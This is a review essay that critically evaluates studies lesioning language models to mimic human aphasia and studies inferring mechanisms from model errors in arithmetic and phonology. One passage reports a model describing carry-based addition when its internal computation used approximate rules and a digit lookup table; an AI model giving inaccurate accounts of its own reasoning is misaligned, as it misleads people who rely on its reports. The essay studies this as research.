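Several lesion studies of language models have looked for familiar types of aphasia, such as Broca's and Wernicke's. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, damaged a Chinese model that can describe pictures and compared its descriptions of a standard drawing with those of 51 patients. After the model lost a single layer or attention head, its text was most similar to that of patients with Wernicke's aphasia, with a score of 0.63, against 0.60 for Broca's aphasia and 0.57 for global aphasia, which affects nearly all language. These gaps are small, and a model that has lost one head usually still writes fluently. Wang and Li report no scores for the undamaged model, which might have resembled the more fluent patients just as closely.

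Wang and Li also removed the most influential 1% of the weights in the model's 224 weight matrices. The model produced text like that of Broca's aphasia after damage to 16 matrices, Wernicke's aphasia after damage to five, and global aphasia after damage to three. They concluded that Broca's aphasia was the hardest to reproduce because it took damage to the most matrices. That follows only if the model had to lose weights from all 16 at once. If damage to any one of them was enough, Broca's aphasia was the easiest to reproduce. The match with global aphasia is the least convincing, since those lesions made the model print random symbols such as "t-000}", which no patient would say.

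Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, chose which units to lesion based on type of aphasia. They compared OLMo, an ordinary language model, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a small router in each layer sends every piece of text to 8 of 64 separate blocks of units called "experts". *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) had already removed single experts from OLMoE and tested it on meaning and grammar. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of each model on texts from people with Broca's aphasia and another on texts from people with Wernicke's, and ranked the units by how much they contributed to this training. They then destroyed up to 2% of the units in the original models, starting from the top of each ranking.

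The damaged models took a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test with a summary score from 0 to 100. Their scores fell as the lesions grew, and fell further than after random lesions of the same size. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more harm than the Broca lesions, while in OLMo the two ended up about equally harmful. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. Clinicians diagnose aphasia below 93.8, so a drop of just over one point would have put any of these models in the aphasic range.

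The chosen units were evidently more necessary than random ones, but they aren't necessarily specialized for whatever Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia impairs, because the ranking may pick out units that matter for all language. There is also no reason why the units that help a model learn to imitate aphasic speech should be the ones whose loss produces it. A better control would destroy the units that contribute most when the model trains on healthy speech.

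The summary score can't reveal the type of aphasia either. In the standard battery, speech counts for 20 points and comprehension, repetition and naming for 10 each, and the examiner doubles the total. Here are two invented patients:

| | Speech | Comprehension | Repetition | Naming | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks little, understands well | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 60 |
| Speaks fluently, understands little | 15 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 60 |

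To establish that they had produced two types of aphasia, Wang and colleagues would have to show that Broca lesions impair speech more than comprehension and that Wernicke lesions do the reverse. They have little direct evidence about type. A classifier assigned 80% to 95% of texts to the intended type, but those texts came from the models trained on aphasic speech, not from the lesioned ones. For the lesioned models, they give the replies to one question, "How are you today?" OLMoE answered "Yes" after a Broca lesion, and OLMo answered "You are not an AI model" after a Wernicke lesion.

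### Recording symptoms instead of syndromes

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, recorded individual symptoms. They damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time in five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about one billion weights. Each layer has seven such matrices. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which earlier words an attention head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it passes on. The other three, the gate, up and down matrices, belong to the MLP, or feed-forward block.

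Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of a matrix's weights to zero, for a total of 2,528 lesions. The damaged models answered 20 prompts, such as "Do you cut grass with an axe?" and a request to repeat the word "catastrophe". Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms from the Text Aphasia Battery, including unclear meaning, made-up words and missing function words. Some lesions had dramatic effects. Without the key matrix in one layer, Gemma described a scene by repeating "The boy is pushing the girl". Without the gate matrix in its first layer, it only repeated the word "the".

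After feed-forward lesions, 59.4% of outputs had at least one symptom, slightly more than the 56.8% after attention lesions. The mix of symptoms also differed, with unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off the topic more common after feed-forward lesions. Roll and colleagues treated the rates of the 21 symptoms as a profile, and measured a distance of 3.7 percentage points between the average profiles for attention and feed-forward lesions. For lesions that destroyed a whole matrix, the distance was 8.1 points. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into groups of three and four, the split between feed-forward and attention gave the largest distance.

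This is weak evidence of specialization. A distance of 3.7 points is about as large as the effect of making a lesion one step more severe. When the researchers used the profile of a single lesion in a held-out model to predict whether it had hit attention or feed-forward weights, they were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. We can therefore learn very little about any one lesion from the average profile.

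It is also unclear which symptoms each kind of damage produces. Roll and colleagues say that attention damage disproportionately impairs fluency and phonology. But false starts, a fluency symptom, were about one point more common after feed-forward lesions. Of the eight largest differences between the two kinds of lesion, only this one and the difference in unclear meaning remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

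### Checks on the scorer and the lesions

The automatic scorer itself might produce such differences. In an earlier study, Roll and colleagues compared Gemini's marks with those of human experts on 561 texts. This time they also had a second model, Gemma 4, mark 300 of the outputs for ten symptoms. The two scorers agreed on 93.6% of marks, but scorers that nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.455 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A third scorer, Qwen, hardly agreed with Gemini beyond chance (0.026).

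In a balanced sample of outputs, the distance between key-matrix and feed-forward lesions was nearly the same whether Gemini or Gemma 4 scored the symptoms, at 9.2 and 9.9 points respectively. But the symptoms that were more common after feed-forward lesions in one model's scores tended to be less common in the other's. The evidence that the lesions differ is stronger than the evidence about how they differ, because simple text statistics that need no scorer, such as the share of distinct words, also separated attention from feed-forward lesions.

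Roll and colleagues checked the ablation method by replacing weights with the matrix's average weight instead of zero, and obtained similar results. This is a weak check because the weights in a matrix average close to zero. The replacement values were only 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced, so the lesion was nearly the same as setting the weights to zero. When the researchers used the average of each row or column instead, the difference between key-matrix and feed-forward lesions matched the original much less closely (0.38 and 0.40, against 0.81, where 1 means the same pattern).

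The effect of a partial lesion also depends on which weights are destroyed. In two layers of Gemma, the researchers lesioned each matrix several times, destroying a random 75% of its weights each time. The average distance between key-matrix and feed-forward profiles was 0.173, compared with 0.135 between repeated lesions of the same matrix. Similarly, in Plaut's reading network, some random lesions in a pathway had the opposite of that pathway's usual effect.

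Comparing targeted lesions with random damage gives clearer evidence that a component is necessary. Destroying the key matrices in Gemma's first 13 layers shortened its answers by about 90%, while removing the same number of weights at random left their length almost unchanged. The symptom scores did not reflect this difference. At least one symptom appeared in 80% of outputs after the key-matrix lesions and in 83% after the random ones. A test designed for aphasia may be a poor way to assess a model that produces so little text.

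### Depth, size and instruction tuning

Lesions in early layers did the most harm, and lesions in the last 30% of layers did almost none. Omissions of function words and word endings were most common after damage to the first layers, and several semantic symptoms, such as unclear meaning, peaked after damage in the first half of the layers. Symptoms of fluency and phonology peaked after damage about 60% of the way through. Roll and colleagues find this order surprising and speculate that the later layers can be devoted to putting a message into words.

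There is good evidence that the early layers are necessary, but the order of the symptoms is not good evidence that grammar comes before phonology in these models. Damage to an early layer distorts the input to every later one, so a grammatical error after early damage need not mean that the early layer handles grammar. The late peaks in phonological symptoms are also based on few cases, since each of these symptoms appeared in about 0.2% of outputs on average. The researchers rescaled every symptom to its own maximum, which makes a peak in a rare symptom look as reliable as one in a common symptom.

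In a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lesions of single layers produced no detectable symptoms, though the researchers tried only a dozen conditions at this size. When they damaged several layers at once, the contrast between gate and key lesions reappeared. With a quarter of the weights gone, 41% of outputs looped after gate lesions, but only 2% after key lesions. The model could evidently do without any one of the single-layer matrices they tested, but it may still use them when intact, since self-repair could have hidden their loss.

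Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to respond to requests, reduced the number of symptoms by 81% but had little effect on their relative frequency. Some of this reduction may reflect differences that existed before the lesions, because a model without this training has only learned to continue text and may fail to answer a question or repeat itself even when undamaged. To measure whether tuning makes a model more resistant to damage, one would have to subtract the symptoms that each model has before the lesion.

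### How closely model symptoms resemble aphasia

For comparison, Gemini marked 6,000 human texts from the AphasiaBank collection, with 1,000 from each of five patient groups and 1,000 from people without aphasia. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the model outputs. Getting stuck on a phrase appeared in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the model outputs.

Symptoms also clustered much more in people than in models. In texts that speech-language experts had marked, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three pairs did in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts matched a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did.

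The next table compares only the stories people told and the models' answers to open-ended prompts. Each figure is the average rate of the symptoms in that category.

| Category | Intact models | Damaged models | Human stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops, stock phrases and drifting off topic | 32.3% | 33.4% | 14.2% |
| Semantic | 4.4% | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| Syntactic | 1.1% | 1.3% | 17.7% |
| Fluency | 0.0% | 1.3% | 15.0% |
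| Phonological | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.6% |

The damaged and intact models have nearly the same rates of "symptoms", so most of them were present on these prompts before any damage. The mismatch with human aphasia therefore partly reflects how the models ordinarily respond. Averaging over all lesions also makes their effects look smaller, because many were slight or in late layers, where damage hardly matters. A fairer comparison would use only lesions that clearly changed the output and subtract the intact model's rates.

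Roll and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on symptom scores. They measured the probability Gemma assigned to 50 texts by people with aphasia and 50 by people without it. The intact model assigned lower probabilities to the aphasic texts, by about half a standard deviation. Destroying a key or gate matrix barely changed this gap, which should have narrowed if either lesion had made the model write more like someone with aphasia.

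Even so, Roll and colleagues could match lesions to syndromes, since one syndrome will always be the nearest. The closest match was between key-matrix lesions and anomic aphasia, with a similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same pattern of symptoms relative to the average. But healthy speakers' texts also matched key-matrix lesions at 0.70, and the damaged models almost never had trouble finding words, which is the defining symptom of anomic aphasia.

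Wang and colleagues destroyed selected units throughout a model, whereas Roll and colleagues damaged random weights in one matrix, so this does not directly refute Wang and colleagues. But a summary score and a single sample reply could not have revealed such a mismatch. Caramazza objected that patients with the same diagnosis may have different functional lesions. With these models, even the diagnosis is doubtful, because they may not have the symptoms that define it.

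### Matching individual patients

Picture naming allows a closer comparison, because researchers can sort each wrong answer by type. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of LLaVA, a 13-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They tried 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units affected and noise strength, and compared the results with those of 278 patients on a 175-picture test. For 79.5% of the patients, at least one combination reproduced the rates of all seven kinds of response, to within the amount that patients' own scores vary between two tests.

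Yang and colleagues report that these matches reflect how the rates go together, not just the range of each rate. But choosing the best of 4,000 combinations for each patient is like choosing whichever functional lesion fits the evidence, so the match alone is weak support. The model's failure to match the patients' rate of formal errors, such as "mat" for *cat*, is more informative. These were the patients' most common wrong-word responses, averaging 20 of 175 pictures, but were much rarer in the damaged model.

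Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) turned this failure into a test in a follow-up study, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients — and Where They Don't*. They point out that LLaVA produces written text rather than speech, so it has nothing like the second stage of Dell's naming model, which retrieves a word's sounds. If patients' formal errors arise at that stage, they should occur on different pictures from LLaVA's formal errors, while semantic errors should tend to occur on the same pictures for both.

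The researchers compared error rates picture by picture with those of 88 patients. The correlations were between 0.32 and 0.50 for six kinds of response. They were 0.11 for formal errors and 0.08 for made-up words unrelated to the target, neither significantly different from zero.

These results fit the theory, but there are reasons for caution:

- The group already knew from the study of 278 patients that formal errors were an exception, so this was not an entirely new prediction.
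- Made-up words that *resemble* the target also come from the second stage in Dell's model, but they did match between patients and LLaVA. The researchers had called the prediction for these errors ambiguous.
- A significant correlation of 0.32 and a non-significant one of 0.11 may not differ reliably. With 175 pictures, and treating the two as independent, the difference gives a p-value of about 0.05.
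- Some pictures may be hard for everyone, because the drawing is ambiguous or the word is rare.

If the result holds up, it suggests that patients' formal errors depend on something LLaVA lacks. That would be evidence about a distinction in human word production, but it would not identify a separate component in the model, which never had the relevant stage.

### Stroke maps as an external standard

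In February 2026 an overlapping group of researchers proposed to judge damaged models against the brain. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, argue that tests of language models lack an outside standard, and that stroke can supply one because it reveals which parts of the brain are necessary for language. Their procedure has three steps:

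1. From patients' brain scans and test results, they fitted an equation for each of 24 brain areas. It predicts the amount of damage there from the patient's mix of errors.
2. They added noise to LLaVA, tested it on picture naming and sentence completion, and put its mix of errors into the equations. This gave a map of the damage one would expect in a patient who made those errors.
3. They compared this map with the actual damage in the five patients whose errors were most like the model's.

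The maps matched better than chance in 67% of the naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence-completion conditions. As in patients, the maps showed damage along a lower pathway in the brain when the errors were mostly semantic, and along an upper pathway when they were mostly sound errors.

However, the predicted map depends only on the mix of errors. If a program picked wrong answers at random, in the same proportions as a particular patient, the equations would give it that patient's predicted lesion, and the five most similar patients would probably have damage in roughly the right places. The program would pass the test without having a language system. Fridriksson and colleagues themselves say that a match does not imply shared mechanisms.

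The noise experiments can show that LLaVA needs certain layers to name pictures, but the brain maps provide no evidence about whether those layers are specialized. A harder test would use the maps to predict something new. For example, if patients with the predicted damage also have trouble repeating sentences, researchers could check whether the damaged model does too.

### Weights shared across languages

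In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (April 2026), Cui, Sun and colleagues recorded the internal activity of six multilingual models as they processed *The Little Prince*, and used it to predict the brain activity of 112 people who listened to the book in English, Chinese or French. When they removed about 1% of the weights, choosing those that were important in all three languages, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60%.

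The models also lost far more than their fit to the brain. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. That model has only about 150,000 pieces of text to choose from, so it would have done better by guessing at random. The lost weights are clearly necessary, but when a lesion destroys everything, one cannot tell whether they were a shared core for language or just something without which the rest of the model produces nonsense.

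Cui and colleagues included models with random ablations as controls. This is a good test of whether it matters which weights are missing, but a random lesion that leaves the model working does not control for the severity of the damage. Comparing the core lesion with a lesion of other weights that raises perplexity by the same amount would help.

Their lesions of language-specific weights are more informative. Removing weights that were especially important for one language left the models generally working but weakened their predictions, mainly for native speakers of that language. These results are reasonable evidence of specialization because each lesion serves as a control for the others. They are not evidence that each language has a separate component, because the removed weights were spread through the model and the researchers chose the 1% cut-off. They also do not show that the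 brain has a shared core, because only the models were lesioned.

### Grammar, meaning and reasoning

Studies of single abilities have found some signs of specialization within language. Wang and colleagues removed one unit at a time and tested the models on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence was grammatical. In OLMoE, the experts linked to Broca's aphasia mattered relatively more for argument structure, the rules about which nouns a verb requires, than those linked to Wernicke's aphasia. In OLMo, the two sets of units had very similar profiles.

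In a small test on a 3-billion-parameter model, Roll and colleagues destroyed 75% of the gate matrix in an early layer. Accuracy fell by 52.5 percentage points on grammar and 30 points on meaning, so the gate matrix was necessary for both abilities. Damage to the key or up matrix had little effect. The larger drop on grammar is weak evidence of specialization, because the grammar questions may have been more sensitive to any damage, and no other lesion harmed meaning more than grammar.

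It is even less clear whether grammar and reasoning depend on different parts of a model. *The LLM Language Network* (2025) uses a method from neuroscience to find units that respond selectively to language, and reports causal evidence that they are specialized. The same method found specialized units for reasoning in some models, but the models differed substantially. These results cannot support a general claim that language models keep reasoning separate from language, because the separation evidently does not appear in every model.

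Finding units selective for language and for reasoning also doesn't dissociate the two abilities. Researchers would have to remove the language units and test reasoning, then remove the reasoning units and test grammar. A model without its language units may fail a reasoning question only because it cannot understand the question, which is also a problem in testing patients with severe aphasia. Arithmetic in digits or puzzles made of symbols would reduce this problem, though a language model may process those with the same units as words. Testing grammar after removing the reasoning units is easier, because researchers only need to compare the probabilities the model assigns to a correct and an incorrect sentence. But reasoning problems usually take more steps than judging a sentence, so a model that failed them and kept its grammar might only have lost some of a capacity that both abilities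 use.

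## Inferring mechanisms from the errors of undamaged models

Undamaged language models also fail selectively. For example, a model may choose correctly between *a* and *an* but be unreliable when asked whether a word begins with a vowel sound. This pattern resembles a patient's dissociation, but it may not mean that the two tasks depend on separate components.

### A deficit without a lesion

MP could presumably read irregular words before the brain damage, so researchers looked for a lesion, L, that would turn the normal system, M, into one that could not. An undamaged model has no L, so its errors follow from M and the conditions of the test, as a healthy person's do. Researchers don't need to assume transparency, because no damage has changed the system. But they also have no earlier, intact state to compare the model with, and it may fail at a task simply because it never learned to do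 it.

The closest human parallel to an undamaged model's errors is a developmental disorder. A child with developmental dyslexia never acquired the ability to read normally, rather than losing it. If the child never learned to convert letters to sounds, the rest of the reading system may have developed differently too, so it may not be a normal system with one part missing. Likewise, a model may do well on one task and badly on a related one because its training text contained many examples of the first and few of the second.

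Researchers who study models have one advantage in that some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. These can show whether the model lost an ability or never developed it.

### Three ways to get 36 + 59 wrong

Arithmetic is a good test case because researchers can specify the possible mechanisms exactly. They need a stable pattern of errors over many sums, since one wrong answer could be an accident. They also need a hypothesis about how each mechanism is likely to fail, because correct carrying and a complete lookup table would both give the right answer every time.

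The correct answer to 36 + 59 is 95. Here is how three mechanisms could go wrong:

- **Carrying:** the model adds 6 and 9, writes 5 and carries 1 to the tens. If it loses the carry, it answers 85.
- **A lookup table of whole sums:** the model retrieves the answer to a similar sum. It answers 94 if it retrieves 36 + 58, or 85 if it retrieves 36 + 49.
- **Approximate rules:** one rule puts the answer between 88 and 97, and another says that it ends in 5. Only 95 fits both. If the estimate is ten too low, the model answers 85. If the last digit is wrong, it might answer 94 or 96.

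All three mechanisms can produce 85, so that answer cannot distinguish them. The researcher has to look at which sums the model gets wrong.

| Cause of the error | Where errors should be most common |
|---|---|
| Lost carry | Sums that need a carry |
| Wrong entry in the lookup table | Sums that are rare in the training text |
| Poor estimate of the size | Sums whose answer is near the edge of an estimated range |
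| Wrong last digit | Particular pairs of last digits, whatever the tens are |

For instance, 31 + 54 needs no carry, so a model that only loses carries should get it right. A model that estimates the size of the sum poorly could still answer 75 instead of 85.

Researchers then have to exclude other explanations. Sums that need a carry might be rarer in the training text, so the comparison should use sums that are equally common. The wording of the question might cause the errors, which researchers can check by presenting the same sums in digits, in words and in a table. Tokenization can also affect the errors, because a model receives text in pieces called tokens, and 36 may be one token or two. Longer answers also give a model more chances to make a mistake.

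### Looking inside models that add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of two sizes of Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, to see how they did arithmetic. They found what they called a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than a carrying algorithm or a table of memorized sums. One or more units implement each rule by responding to a pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one unit raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Many such small increases together make 158 the most likely answer.

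About 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's performance. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these units to a rule. When they switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model fails when it has too few rules for a problem, using 50 problems that it got right and 50 that it got wrong. More of the rule units applied to the problems it got wrong, but those units gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Nobody could have discovered this from the model's answers alone.

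They also examined Pythia's checkpoints, starting with the earliest one that was good at arithmetic. At every checkpoint, removing 25 relevant units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned to carry and then lost the ability, at least since that first checkpoint.

These results may depend on tokenization. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it never receives the separate digits that carrying requires. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with one token per digit might work differently.

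In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, adds 36 and 59. One path estimated that the answer was near 92. Another used a lookup table for last digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they produced 95. The model thus combined two of the mechanisms above, approximate rules and a lookup table, though only for last digits in the case of the table.

The same entry for 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a citation to a journal founded around 1960. The volume number ended in 6, so the publication year had to end in 5. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the table to get the last digit.

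When asked how it had got 95, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its correct answer and its explanation both fitted a carrying algorithm, so they would have misled a researcher who had no other evidence. The model had learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and it had learned this separately from how to add.

### Errors in longer sums

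Leading models now add short numbers easily, but *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026) reports that every leading model it tested performed poorly as the numbers grew longer. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

One kind of error was misalignment, in which the model shifts one number by a column or more. The frequency of these errors often rose and fell regularly as the numbers got longer, and tokenization may explain this. If a model receives numbers in groups of three digits, a nine-digit number divides evenly but a ten-digit number leaves one digit over. A researcher who tested only one length could mistake a problem with token boundaries for a problem with addition.

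The other kind was the close carry error, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. A model that lost carries at random should lose them just as often when a column adds up to 17, so mistakes around ten suggest that the model estimates whether a column reaches ten. However, the percentages combine both kinds of error, so they do not show how strongly carry errors cluster around ten.

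Close carry errors were largely consistent with each borderline column failing independently with probability *p*. The chance of getting all *n* such columns right is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, the model succeeds on 96% of sums with two borderline columns but only 45% of sums with forty. It would seem unable to do long sums, although it used the same mechanism for them as for the short sums it usually got right.

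A digit that is wrong by one can have two causes. Suppose a column contains 7, 5 and 4, which add up to 16, and a carry of 1 arrives from the right. The model should write 7 but writes 6. It may have lost the carry, or added the column wrongly and got 15. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) separates these cases with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from the model's internal activity. If the probe reads 16, the model probably lost the carry.

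In errors of this kind, the internal activity stayed close to the boundary between the correct digit and its neighbour. In the other errors it was much more scattered, which suggests a different type of failure. But a probe can detect information that the model does not use, so changing the carry inside the model and checking whether the answer changes would be a stronger test.

### Choosing *an* without reporting the sound

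*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) examines the gap between choosing *a* or *an* and answering questions about sounds. Kim and Lee studied three small models from 2024 and 2025, and found a direction in each model's internal representation of words that separated words like *apple* from words like *banana*. They then tested the direction on exceptions such as *hour* and *university*, whose first letters are misleading. It classified all 41 correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma.

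Next, Kim and Lee created 500 artificial words that were new to the models and moved each one along this direction. In a translation task, this switched the models' preference from *a* to *an*. The same change had only weak and inconsistent effects when they asked the models directly whether the words began with a vowel sound or a consonant sound. A researcher who used only the direct questions might have concluded that the models had no information about the sounds.

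Kim and Lee interpret this as a dissociation between using a sound and reporting it, which they attribute to training. A model can learn which article to use from ordinary text, but it has to learn statements about sounds from descriptions of pronunciation.

A simpler possibility is that the direction records which article usually comes before a word, not how the word sounds. In that case, it would contain no information about sound for the models to report. The exceptions do not rule this out, because *hour* also follows *an* in the training text. The question format could also be responsible, since a small model may be bad at answering yes-or-no questions about meaningless words. Asking the same questions about real words would help test this.

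Rhyme is better evidence that a model can learn about sounds from text alone. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a probe to identify the speech sounds in a word from its representation in a small Llama model. The probe was right for about 96% of words, compared with 42% with random representations. Some of this success may reflect spelling. But when they replaced one vowel's direction in the model with another's, the model tended to suggest words that rhymed with the new vowel. They also found an attention head that raised the scores of similar-sounding words, including pieces of words in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese script, which English spelling cannot explain.

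### A stage that a model lacks by design

Yang and colleagues damaged LLaVA and compared its picture naming with that of 88 patients. Their main argument depends on even the undamaged model having no stage that retrieves the sounds of words, so it matters whether text-trained models represent sound. They argue that if the model's errors match patients' errors only where sounds are not involved, this is independent evidence that people have such a stage, separate from the one that selects the word. Dell's models cannot provide this evidence because he built both stages into them.

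The patients gave 165,375 scored responses over 1,007 sessions. LLaVA made about 37 million naming attempts, with 50 random versions of each kind of damage. The correlations below measure how strongly the patients and the model tended to give each type of response to the same pictures.

| Response | Did the researchers predict a match? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 0.50 |
| Semantic error | Yes | 0.32 |
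| Mixed error | Yes | 0.41 |
| Unrelated real word | Yes | 0.44 |
| Made-up word similar to the target | Unclear | 0.35 |
| No response | Unclear | 0.42 |
| Formal error | No | 0.11 |
| Made-up word unlike the target | No | 0.08 |

The correlation for correct answers was only 0.13 before the damage, so the intact model's errors on particular pictures do not fully explain the match.

Some evidence casts doubt on the premise that LLaVA lacks a sound stage. Yang and colleagues define such a stage by three operations: retrieving individual speech sounds, assembling them into syllables with stress, and letting similar-sounding words compete. McLaughlin and colleagues found something like the first and third in a text-trained model when its task was to find rhymes. *PhonologyBench* (2024) reports that language models did surprisingly well on English sound tasks, though worse than the baselines.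 One of the models tested was LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a close relative of the language model inside LLaVA.

LLaVA may still not use sounds when it names a picture, since it only has to write the word. Researchers would have to test this hypothesis, because they can't confirm it from the model's design. They could look for directions in LLaVA that represent speech sounds, remove them, and see whether its formal errors change.

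Even if the stage is missing, its absence may not explain the mismatch. Yang and colleagues compare a missing stage to a controlled lesion, but a controlled lesion can be compared with an intact version of the same system. There is no otherwise identical LLaVA with a stage for sound, and the model differs from people in many other ways. Yang and colleagues do propose the right experiment, which is to add a module for sound and see whether formal errors then match.

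They also say that a match for formal errors in a model trained only on text would challenge the two-stage theory. Their results hint at such a match. When layer 19 was damaged, the correlation for formal errors rose to 0.27. With 175 pictures, that would give a p-value of about 0.0003, low enough to remain significant after correction for testing 40 layers. This is hard to describe as no match, although the overall correlation was much lower.

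In their supplement, Yang and colleagues also report tests of four smaller models run with different software. Only one or two of the eight response types matched in each, and very few matched when they ran the original LLaVA with that software. This second set-up produced mostly unrelated words and almost no semantic or formal errors, so it could not test most of the predictions. But LLaVA's architecture was the same in both set-ups, so architecture alone cannot explain why six types matched in one and so few in the other.
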